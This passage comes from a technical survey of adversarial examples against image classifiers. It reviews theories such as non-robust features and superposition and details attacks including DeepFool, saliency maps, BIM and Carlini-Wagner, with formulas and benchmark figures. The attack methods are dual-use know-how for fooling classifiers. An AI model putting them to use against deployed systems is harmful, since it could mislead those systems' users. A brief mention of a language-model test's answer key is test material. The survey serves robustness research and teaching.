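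Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed that something is passed on, but said it had to be features that work on real images. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and the green background would be a useful clue. This is a fair answer, though Wallace's results do show that learning from wrong labels isn't unique to adversarial examples.

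The most informative challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that avoids features other networks share. Each step lowers both the loss for the target class on the network under attack and the average loss for the correct class on ten other networks. The resulting images fool the first network but not the other ten. He compared this attack with a standard one on CIFAR-10, using the same L∞ budget of 8/255 for both.

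| | Standard attack (PGD) | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Some adversarial examples therefore neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful. This is good evidence for the proposed explanation of transfer, because removing the shared features removed both effects. Even with the standard attack, though, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbation. It gave 40.4% of normal images the wrong label that training had paired with their class.

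Nakkiran also created adversarial examples from data with no fragile features. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust when trained for only a single pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They had claimed that fixing the "bugs" would not be enough.

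Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. They scored each network relative to one trained the same way on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Non-robust features are thus more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training than general knowledge about objects. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the "robust" dataset had only limited robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens the 2019 claim that training on such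 a dataset makes networks robust.

### Crowded representations

More recent work studies the features inside a network, where a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, such as one that stands for fur. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting their directions overlap. This works because few features are active in any one image, so they rarely interfere with each other.

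*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit the overlaps. If 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by only 0.2 raises the target feature's reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, even though that feature isn't in the image. Networks can learn thresholds that suppress small amounts of interference, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural images never do, and pass the effect from layer to layer.

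Overlap is common in current models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18 must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. The evidence that overlap causes adversarial examples is strongest in small artificial models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability in such models more than tripled as superposition formed, with the perturbation limited to a tenth of the average input's size. It describes the evidence for deep networks as more indirect, because it consists of correlations between attack patterns and the overlaps in the final layer.

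Superposition can't be the whole cause. A linear MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and only ten classes, so it doesn't need to represent more features than it has dimensions, yet Szegedy and colleagues fooled one with about as much distortion as they needed for deep networks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that networks are fooled because the inputs they assign to a class vary in far too many dimensions, and that robustness would require reducing that number. The confident answers that the maxout network gave to random noise in 2014 fit this explanation well.

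### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true together, because they address different parts of the problem. Non-robust features help explain what a network relies on and why attacks transfer. Near-linearity helps explain why a single gradient is often enough to find an error. Both can contribute to the same attack, which can shift many non-robust features a little so that their effects on the score add up. Superposition adds another way for small effects to accumulate.

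A tilted boundary may be either a feature or a bug. If images vary only slightly in some direction, but that variation really differs between classes, tilting the boundary towards it improves accuracy and creates a non-robust feature. The tilt is a bug if it only helps the network memorise mislabelled examples. Tanay and Griffin's most tilted SVMs did worse on new images, so their tilt was mostly a bug, while the relabelling experiments suggest non-robust features. Nakkiran's attacks suggest that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has both.

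The evidence against two of the older ideas is stronger. The idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets doesn't fit the long ranges of ε over which the label stays wrong. Adversarial examples also can't all lie off the data manifold, because the errors on the spheres were on it, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites a 2019 study by Stutz and others that found adversarial examples on the manifold too.

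Apart from the limit for the spheres, none of these explanations predicts how small a perturbation will fool a given network, and none has replaced the others. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists boundary geometry, non-robust features and local linearity as possible sources, then investigates another, the directions that a network's layers amplify least.

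## What was gained by taking many small steps or changing few pixels?

FGSM computes the gradient once and uses it for the whole perturbation. In 2015 and 2016, three research groups published attacks that recompute the gradients after each change to the image. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary in L2 distance. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps within an L∞ budget.

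### Jumping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, at EPFL in Lausanne, wanted to measure how robust a network is. They defined robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label, relative to the size of the image. L-BFGS was too slow to measure robustness on large datasets, and FGSM overestimated it.

For a linear model with two classes, an exact formula gives the distance. Write the score as f(x) = w·x + b, so that the boundary lies where f(x) = 0. The shortest perturbation that reaches it is:

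- δ = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the score was 3·x1 + 4·x2, and the answer changed when the score rose by 5. If the attack starts at (0, 0), then f(x) = 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5. At the start f(x) is −5, w is (3, 4) and ‖w‖² is 25, so δ = 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), the same result as before. One step is enough because the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere.

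DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and moves the image to where the decision boundary would then be. Because the network's gradient changes from point to point, DeepFool computes a new gradient there and repeats the process until the label changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

Suppose f(x) = x² − 1 has a single input, and the attack starts at x = 3, a distance of 2 from the boundary at x = 1. At x = 3, f is 8 and its slope is 6, so the first step lowers x by 8/6, to 1.67. The next two steps take it to 1.13 and 1.01. Each step brings x closer to the boundary without crossing it, which often happens in practice too. The attack therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which in this example moves x to 0.97, just past the boundary.

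With more than two classes, the original class has a boundary with each of the others. At every step, DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary and jumps to the nearest:

- Distance to class k ≈ (score of the original class − score of class k) / ‖difference between the gradients of the two scores‖

The class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Suppose class A's score leads class B's by 2 and class C's by 1. If the gap to B closes by 4 for each unit of distance and the gap to C closes by 1, B's boundary is 0.5 away and C's is 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards B. The attacker can't choose a different class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the guide to a software collection of attacks, explains that DeepFool works only as an untargeted attack.

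DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On the four small networks where Moosavi-Dezfooli's group timed DeepFool, FGSM and L-BFGS, DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS, and its perturbations were slightly smaller. On ImageNet, they compared it only with FGSM. For the CaffeNet network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.27% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%.

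FGSM is at a disadvantage in L2, so the researchers also tested an L∞ version of DeepFool. Like FGSM, it changes every input by the same amount, but it calculates the amount needed. In the example with two inputs, that amount is 5/7, or about 0.71. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the L∞ version's perturbations were about a third to half the size of FGSM's. Part of that gap again comes from FGSM using a single ε for all images.

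DeepFool takes the step that looks best at each iteration, so it can't guarantee the smallest perturbation overall. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's later attack produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to question the value of training on FGSM examples. They trained each small network for five more epochs on adversarial examples alone. Examples from DeepFool made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and slightly reduced errors on ordinary images. FGSM examples sometimes made a network less robust, and they raised the ordinary error rate of one CIFAR-10 network from 11.5% to 21.2%.

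The researchers suspected that FGSM's changes were so large that some altered digits really had become other digits. Robustness also fell when they doubled or tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, which supports this explanation. But they measured robustness with DeepFool, which had also supplied the better training examples, so the gain might have been smaller under a different attack.

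### Changing only a few pixels

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to keep the number of changed input features (the L0 norm of the change) small. They argued that this matters for inputs such as malware, which can't be altered as freely as an image.

Their attack uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how each class score responds to each pixel. For an MNIST network, the table has 784 × 10 entries. FGSM's gradient combines a pixel's effects on all the classes into a single number, its effect on the loss. The Jacobian keeps the classes separate, so the attack can look for pixels that raise the target class and lower the others. For a pair of pixels and a target class t:

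- α is the rate at which the score of t changes when both pixels get brighter.
- β is the rate at which the sum of all the other scores changes.
- Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest value of −α·β.

The attack sets both pixels to full brightness and removes them from the search, so it never undoes a change. It then computes a new Jacobian and chooses the next pair. It stops when the network outputs t or when it has changed the maximum number of pixels.

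The attack selects pixels in pairs because few single pixels both raise the target score and lower the other scores. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel raises the target score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other scores at a rate of 0.1. Another lowers the other scores at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target score at a rate of 0.5. Together they meet both conditions, with a combined rate of 4.5 for the target score (α) and −5.9 for the other scores (β).

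The scores in this rule are the logits. With probabilities, the second condition would add nothing, because probabilities sum to 1 and so β would equal −α. The researchers also found that the softmax produced extreme slopes, which made the choice of pixels worse.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" tested its attack on 30,000 MNIST images, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits while changing at most 14.5% of its pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second.

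A version that turned pixels black instead of white succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network less information to use. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are fewer pixels to remove. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, which fits an attack that can only turn pixels white.

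In an online study, people correctly read 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The paper describes the smaller changes as imperceptible, but the study tested only whether people could read the digits, not whether they noticed the changes. In the paper's experiments, neighbouring pixels always differed more in altered images than in ordinary ones, so even a simple check could have detected these attacks.

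### Why the search over pairs doesn't scale

The number of pixel pairs grows with the square of the number of input values. Carlini and Wagner calculated that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, or nearly 70 billion, on their ImageNet network, which has 268,203 input values. For MNIST, the figure is about 600,000. When they searched single pixels instead, the success rate fell so far that they counted the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

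On smaller images, the attack's main advantage is speed. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) introduced versions that also use the network's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10, these were more than 50 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack and sometimes produced competitive results.

Later attacks avoided searching over pairs of pixels, which made it practical to change only a few pixels on ImageNet. For example, *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that ordinary gradient methods can reduce.

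Even without pairs, gradients are an unreliable guide to large changes in single pixels. A gradient describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, but the saliency attack turns pixels fully white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel partway through searches on five ImageNet networks. The correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were nearly useless or even misleading.

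The paper's own attack therefore uses gradients to pick candidate pixels but keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to an error. The attack's failure rate was 9 to 29 percentage points higher without this check. With the check, changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph was enough to reduce a standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 3.3%. However, this attack is untargeted, so its task is easier than the saliency attack's.

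### Small steps within a budget

The simplest way to improve FGSM is to repeat it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced BIM, which starts with x′ = x and then repeats this update:

- x′ ← Clip(x′ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x′, y)))

Here α is the step size, not the α of the saliency attack. Clip moves each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. If ε is 8, a pixel that starts at 250 has to stay between 242 and 255. Projected gradient descent uses almost the same loop but usually starts from a random point.

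The researchers set α to 1, so each pixel changes by at most one brightness level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25·ε, where ε is the limit on a pixel's total change. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a pixel to reach the limit with a few steps left, without requiring too much computation.

Small steps help when the loss is curved. In the earlier example of a pixel whose change d alters the loss by d − 5d², an FGSM step of 0.3 overshot the peak at d = 0.1 and left the loss 0.15 below its starting value. BIM with steps of 0.04 moves to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The slope is negative at 0.12, so the attack goes back to 0.08 and then alternates between these two values. At both, the loss is 0.048 above its starting value, close to the maximum increase of 0.05. BIM can therefore use less than its full budget when a smaller change raises the loss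 more.

On ImageNet photographs, BIM had a limited advantage over FGSM. In Kurakin and colleagues' second paper of 2016, on adversarial training, FGSM with a budget of 16 caused an Inception v3 network to misclassify 65% of 1,000 images, while BIM raised this to 78%. The gap was wider when they counted an answer as wrong only if the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses, with error rates of 46% for FGSM and 76% for BIM.

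The first paper measured accuracy at budgets from 2 to 128 brightness steps. FGSM's effect barely changed up to ε = 32, then slowly grew until accuracy was almost zero at ε = 128, by which point people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving at larger budgets.

### Aiming at the least likely class

An error rate doesn't distinguish small mistakes from absurd ones. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the network mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues considered such errors uninteresting, so they targeted the class that the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. For a good classifier, this class is usually unrelated to the picture, so the attack might have to make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane.

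The iterative least-likely-class method uses the same step size, clipping and number of steps as BIM. It subtracts the step instead of adding it, and uses the loss for the least likely class, t:

- x′ ← Clip(x′ − α · sign(∇x L(θ, x′, t)))

The target is the class that the network ranks last of 1,000, so the researchers can't make their attack look better by picking easy targets. The attack has to raise that class above all the others, so moving the image just across the nearest decision boundary isn't enough.

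This table gives Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet under three of the attacks. Without an attack it was about 78%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Surprisingly, the targeted least-likely-class method also caused far more errors of any kind than BIM. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain why BIM levelled off at about 26%. The images it failed to change can't have been especially robust, because the targeted method fooled the network on nearly all images within the same perturbation limit.

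These figures count any wrong answer as a success, so they don't show how often the network chose the least likely class. Carlini and Wagner measured this by searching for the smallest successful ε for each image, as they had with FGSM, but taking repeated steps of 1/256. On ImageNet, repeated steps reached the least likely class in 98% of cases and a random target in 99%, compared with 0% and 2% for FGSM. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeated steps always reached even the hardest target. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, both methods succeeded every time with an average change of 0.004. So when the attacker could choose the best budget for each image, taking many steps helped almost exclusively in targeted attacks. An iterative attack can change direction after each step, while FGSM moves only along one straight line.

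One-step adversarial training gave almost no protection against the iterative attack. At ε = 16, the network that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way was 73.9% accurate under the one-step attack used in its training, but 1.5% accurate under the iterative version.

However, iterative perturbations depend more on the exact network than FGSM's do. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled another trained from a different random start. The figure was 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods overfit to one network's weights. Iterative perturbations also survived printing and photographing less well than FGSM's.

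### The attacks up to 2016

The table below compares these attacks with the earlier ones. A step of DeepFool or the saliency attack takes more computation than a step of BIM, because it needs a separate gradient for each class considered.

| Attack | Norm | Targeted? | Gradient steps | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack (2013) | L1 in the experiments | Two classes only | Many | Most damage within a budget |
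| L-BFGS (2013) | L2 | Yes | Many, for each value of c | Smallest change |
| FGSM (2014) | L∞ | Either | 1 | Most damage within a budget |
| DeepFool (2015) | L2, with an L∞ version | No | Usually under 3 | Smallest change |
| Saliency map attack (2015) | L0 | Yes | About 16 on MNIST | Few changed pixels, up to a limit |
| BIM (2016) | L∞ | No | 20 at ε = 16 | Most damage within a budget |
| Iterative least-likely-class method (2016) | L∞ | Yes | 20 at ε = 16 | Chosen class within a budget |

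## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find the smallest change?

The earlier attacks were poorly suited to finding the smallest change that produces a chosen class. L-BFGS was slow, DeepFool couldn't target a chosen class, and the saliency map attack didn't work on large photographs. In August 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced three attacks for this purpose, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. They wanted strong attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to stop almost every attack known at the time.

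The L2 attack is the basis of the other two. Carlini and Wagner designed it by listing several options for each part and measuring which ones led to the smallest perturbations.

### Replacing the condition with a function

The attacker wants the smallest δ for which the network labels x + δ as the target class t. Carlini and Wagner replaced this condition, which gradient methods can't handle, with a function f that should be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t:

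- Minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), subject to every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The L-BFGS attack solves a problem of the same form, with cross-entropy as f. Its constant c multiplies the distance, whereas in the Carlini-Wagner attack c multiplies f, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target class.

They compared seven candidates for f. In the formulas below, Fi is the probability of class i and Zi is its logit. The symbol (z)⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of it. "Max" refers to the highest value among all classes except t. As printed, the candidates are:

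- f1 = −(cross-entropy loss for class t) + 1
- f2 = (max Fi − Ft)⁺
- f3 = softplus(max Fi − Ft) − ln 2
- f4 = (0.5 − Ft)⁺
- f5 = −ln(2Ft − 2)
- f6 = (max Zi − Zt)⁺
- f7 = softplus(max Zi − Zt) − ln 2

Two of these formulas, f1 and f5, must contain printing errors. The cross-entropy loss is −ln Ft, so f1 as printed equals ln Ft + 1. This is zero or negative when the target's probability is below about 0.37, and minimising it would drive the image away from the target class. Reversing both signs gives ordinary cross-entropy minus a constant. In f5, 2Ft − 2 is never positive because a probability can't exceed 1, so the logarithm is undefined. The obvious correction is −ln(2Ft), which reaches zero at a probability of 0.5. But this also differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, which would make f5 the same attack as f1. The two had different results, so it is unclear what function the researchers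 tested as f5.

The fourth candidate, f4, has a smaller flaw. With ten classes, the target class can have the highest probability even if that probability is below 0.5, so f4 may still be positive after the attack has succeeded.

Carlini later used the list in *find bug in paper*, a test for language models on his website. The model has to identify which of the seven formulas break the stated condition. The answer key lists f1, f3, f4, f5 and f7, but it seems to be wrong about f3 and f7, since softplus(z) is at most ln 2 exactly when z is at most 0.

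The researchers tested the candidates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the same ranking on both. The table shows the average size of the successful perturbations on MNIST, with the success rate in brackets.

| Function | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 (probability margin) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
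| f3 (smooth version of f2) | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 (target probability below 0.5) | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 (log of target probability) | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 (logit margin) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 (smooth version of f6) | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The small average perturbations for f2, f3 and f4 against the hardest targets are misleading because they cover only the few images on which these functions worked. Carlini and Wagner chose f6, the logit margin, and reported a threefold gap between the best and worst functions. They called cross-entropy the worst, but this doesn't match their table, where cross-entropy never failed and its perturbations were 25–29% larger than those of the logit margin.

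Even these gaps may be overstated, because the table may list squared distances. The finished L2 attack needed average changes of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 on MNIST for the same three kinds of target. The squares of these numbers are about 1.8, 3.1 and 6.8, which is close to the row for f6. If the table does list squares, a factor of three in it is a factor of about 1.7 in actual distance.

### Why the logit margin works

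Carlini and Wagner explained the differences by tracking a network's outputs along the path from an image to an adversarial example. On the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, the target's logit rose almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for most of the path and rising steeply near the boundary.

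A function built on the probability, such as f4, has a gradient that follows the same curve. The average gradient was about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. Near the original image, moving a small distance lowers the combined total of distance and c times f only if c times the gradient is greater than 1, so c has to be about a million before the image moves. Once the image has moved a little, the gradient grows quickly, and with so large a c the search takes whatever route to the target class lowers f fastest, with little regard for distance. When the researchers tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was about a million.

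No single c suits both ends of such a path. Flat outputs had also stalled the 2013 evasion attack on small neural networks.

Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, which largely cancels the flat part of the curve. Its slope with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − Ft). This is nearly −1 when the target's probability is close to 0 and −0.5 when it is 0.5, so the pull is strong at the start and weaker near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner wrote that the argument for cross-entropy is similar, but it doesn't fit this slope. The table supports this reading, since the three functions that often failed are the ones that use probabilities without a logarithm.

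A more likely weakness of cross-entropy is that it never reaches zero. The one-pixel example from the discussion of L-BFGS, in which the label changes at δ = 0.5, illustrates this. Minimising δ² + c·f gives these results:

| c | Best δ with cross-entropy | Best δ with the logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

With cross-entropy, a larger c always moves the pixel further, because a more confident answer lowers the loss a little more. Only c = 0.5 gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The logit margin is zero at the boundary and beyond it, so every c above 0.25 gives that change.

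### Searching for c

Real networks aren't linear, and too large a c makes the results somewhat worse even with the logit margin. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary, because the first steps moved directly toward the target class without keeping the distance small.

Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that works. If the attack succeeds, the next round tries a smaller c, and if it fails, a larger one. Using the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

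Each round is a complete optimisation. The researchers used Adam, a version of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each value separately. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. To compare the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Adam usually got close to its final result within 1,000 steps, so much of this was a precaution. In the code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py*, Carlini (2016) set nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps.

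### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to ensure this. The first, projected gradient descent, takes an ordinary step and then resets any value outside the range to the nearer limit. This can work poorly with optimisers such as Adam, which use information from earlier steps to compute the next one, because the clipping changes the image without updating that information.

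The second way lets pixel values go outside the valid range and clips them only when computing f. A pixel can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it don't affect f. The gradient of f for that pixel is therefore zero, so f doesn't help the optimiser bring it back.

The third way, which they adopted, is a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts a new number w for each pixel, and the attack converts it into a brightness:

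- x + δ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the brightness lies between 0 and 1 for any w. A w of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser can therefore use any value of w without clipping. Exactly black or white pixels would need an infinite w, so the code changes the scaling slightly to keep w finite.

This choice mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit margin as f and random targets on MNIST, the average change was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside f. Projection worked as well as tanh, whose main advantage is that it works with any optimiser.

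### Choosing how confident the error should be

The final version of f has one more setting, the confidence parameter κ:

- f(x′) = max(max Zi − Zt, −κ)

The complete L2 attack searches for the w that minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1). With κ = 0, f is the same as f6 and stops falling once the target's logit matches the highest logit among the other classes. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ.

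Suppose a network has three classes (A, B and the target) and is given an image from class A. The table shows several possible changes to the image.

| Logits (A, B, target) | Margin (max Zi − Zt) | f with κ = 0 | f with κ = 5 | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 4, 4.5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 3, 4, 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 67% |
| 1, 2, 7 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 99.1% |
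| 0, 1, 9 | −8 | 0 | −5 | 99.95% |

In the second row, B scores higher than A, so the margin now compares the target with B. In the third row, the network outputs the target. With κ = 0, f is at its minimum there and only the distance still matters, so the optimiser moves the image back towards the original until the target scores only just above the other classes. With κ = 5, continuing to the fourth row lowers f by another 4, so the optimiser will make a larger change to the image. The fifth row doesn't lower f any further with either setting.

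Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to find the smallest changes. They used larger values to make examples that transfer to other networks, since an image that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. To test this, they trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training images and attacked one. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, and stayed near 100% after that.

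### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small move makes the result worse even though a better solution lies farther away. To reduce this risk, the attack also starts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Rounding the finished image to whole brightness levels can move a value by up to 0.002, which may undo an attack that only just crossed the boundary. When that happened, the researchers changed one value at a time to another permitted level until the attack worked again. This never failed, and all their success rates are for images with whole-number values.

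### Changing as few pixels as possible

The same method doesn't work for the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels. A pixel counts once whether it has changed by 0.3 or by 0.2, so shrinking the change doesn't lower the count until the change reaches exactly zero. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no information about which pixels to restore.

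Carlini and Wagner got around this by using the L2 attack to eliminate pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. At the resulting adversarial image, compute the gradient of f with respect to each pixel.
3. Multiply the size of each pixel's gradient by the size of its change. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering f.
4. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, and freeze it there.
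5. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat from step 2 until the attack fails.

The last successful image has changes only in the pixels that the attack couldn't do without. The set may not be the smallest possible, because the method never unfreezes a pixel. (Taken literally, the published formula would freeze the most useful pixel, because the gradient of f is negative in the direction that helps the attack. The researchers' explanation makes clear that they meant the least useful one.)

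Step 3 uses the gradient because a small change to an influential pixel can matter more than a large change to an unimportant one. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it produced final images with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

The saliency map attack adds pixels instead of removing them. Each round of the Carlini-Wagner attack saves time by starting from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. The attack starts with a very small c, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, instead of using a binary search.

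### Limiting the largest change

The L∞ norm works poorly with gradient descent because its gradient depends only on the largest change. Suppose the two largest changes are 0.5 and 0.499. The norm penalises only the first, so descent shrinks it, while f may push the second above 0.5. At the next step the norm penalises only the second, and the first may grow again. The search can go back and forth like this with almost no progress.

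Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

- Minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum, over all values, of (|δi| − τ)⁺

With τ = 0.4, both changes in the example exceed the threshold, so the attack reduces them together. (The published formula omits the absolute value signs, but they are needed to count large reductions in brightness too.) The threshold starts at 1. After each round, if every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. If any change is still above τ, the attack stops. At this rate, the threshold takes about 17 rounds to reach 0.16, the average result for random targets on MNIST, and about 41 rounds to reach 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10.

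### How much smaller were the changes?

The table below shows the average change each attack needed, measured in the norm it was designed for. DeepFool can't target a chosen class, so it has no results for random targets. Every attack listed succeeded 100% of the time in these tests.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
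|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 |
| L0 | Saliency map attack | 20 | 56 | 20 | 58 |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | n/a | 0.85 | n/a |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| L∞ | Repeated FGSM steps | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |

The new attacks found much smaller changes than earlier attacks in L2 and L0. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had an L2 length of 0.85, five times the new L2 attack's 0.17. The saliency map attack changed more than twice as many pixels as the new L0 attack in every comparison. Using probabilities instead of logits in the saliency map attack reduced the number of changed pixels somewhat on MNIST, to 45 for random targets, but increased it on CIFAR-10, to 110.

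In L∞, the Carlini-Wagner attack improved only slightly on earlier methods, and in one case it did worse. For the easiest CIFAR-10 target, it needed a change of 0.0092, while repeated FGSM steps needed 0.0078. Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer examples in every case is therefore slightly too strong, although they also describe the L∞ results as "comparable in quality to prior work".

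On ImageNet, all three attacks reached every random target. The L0 attack changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels (about 0.5%) for a random target, 48 when untargeted, and 5,200 for the least likely class. It was the first published L0 attack to reach chosen classes on this dataset. The L2 attack needed an average change of 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class.

Carlini and Wagner counted any image with the target label as a success, however large the change, so the size of the changes is better evidence of the attack's strength than its 100% success rate. They wrote that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness level. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, but the average change was about one and a half levels for random targets and about two and a half for the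 least likely class, which is still extremely small.

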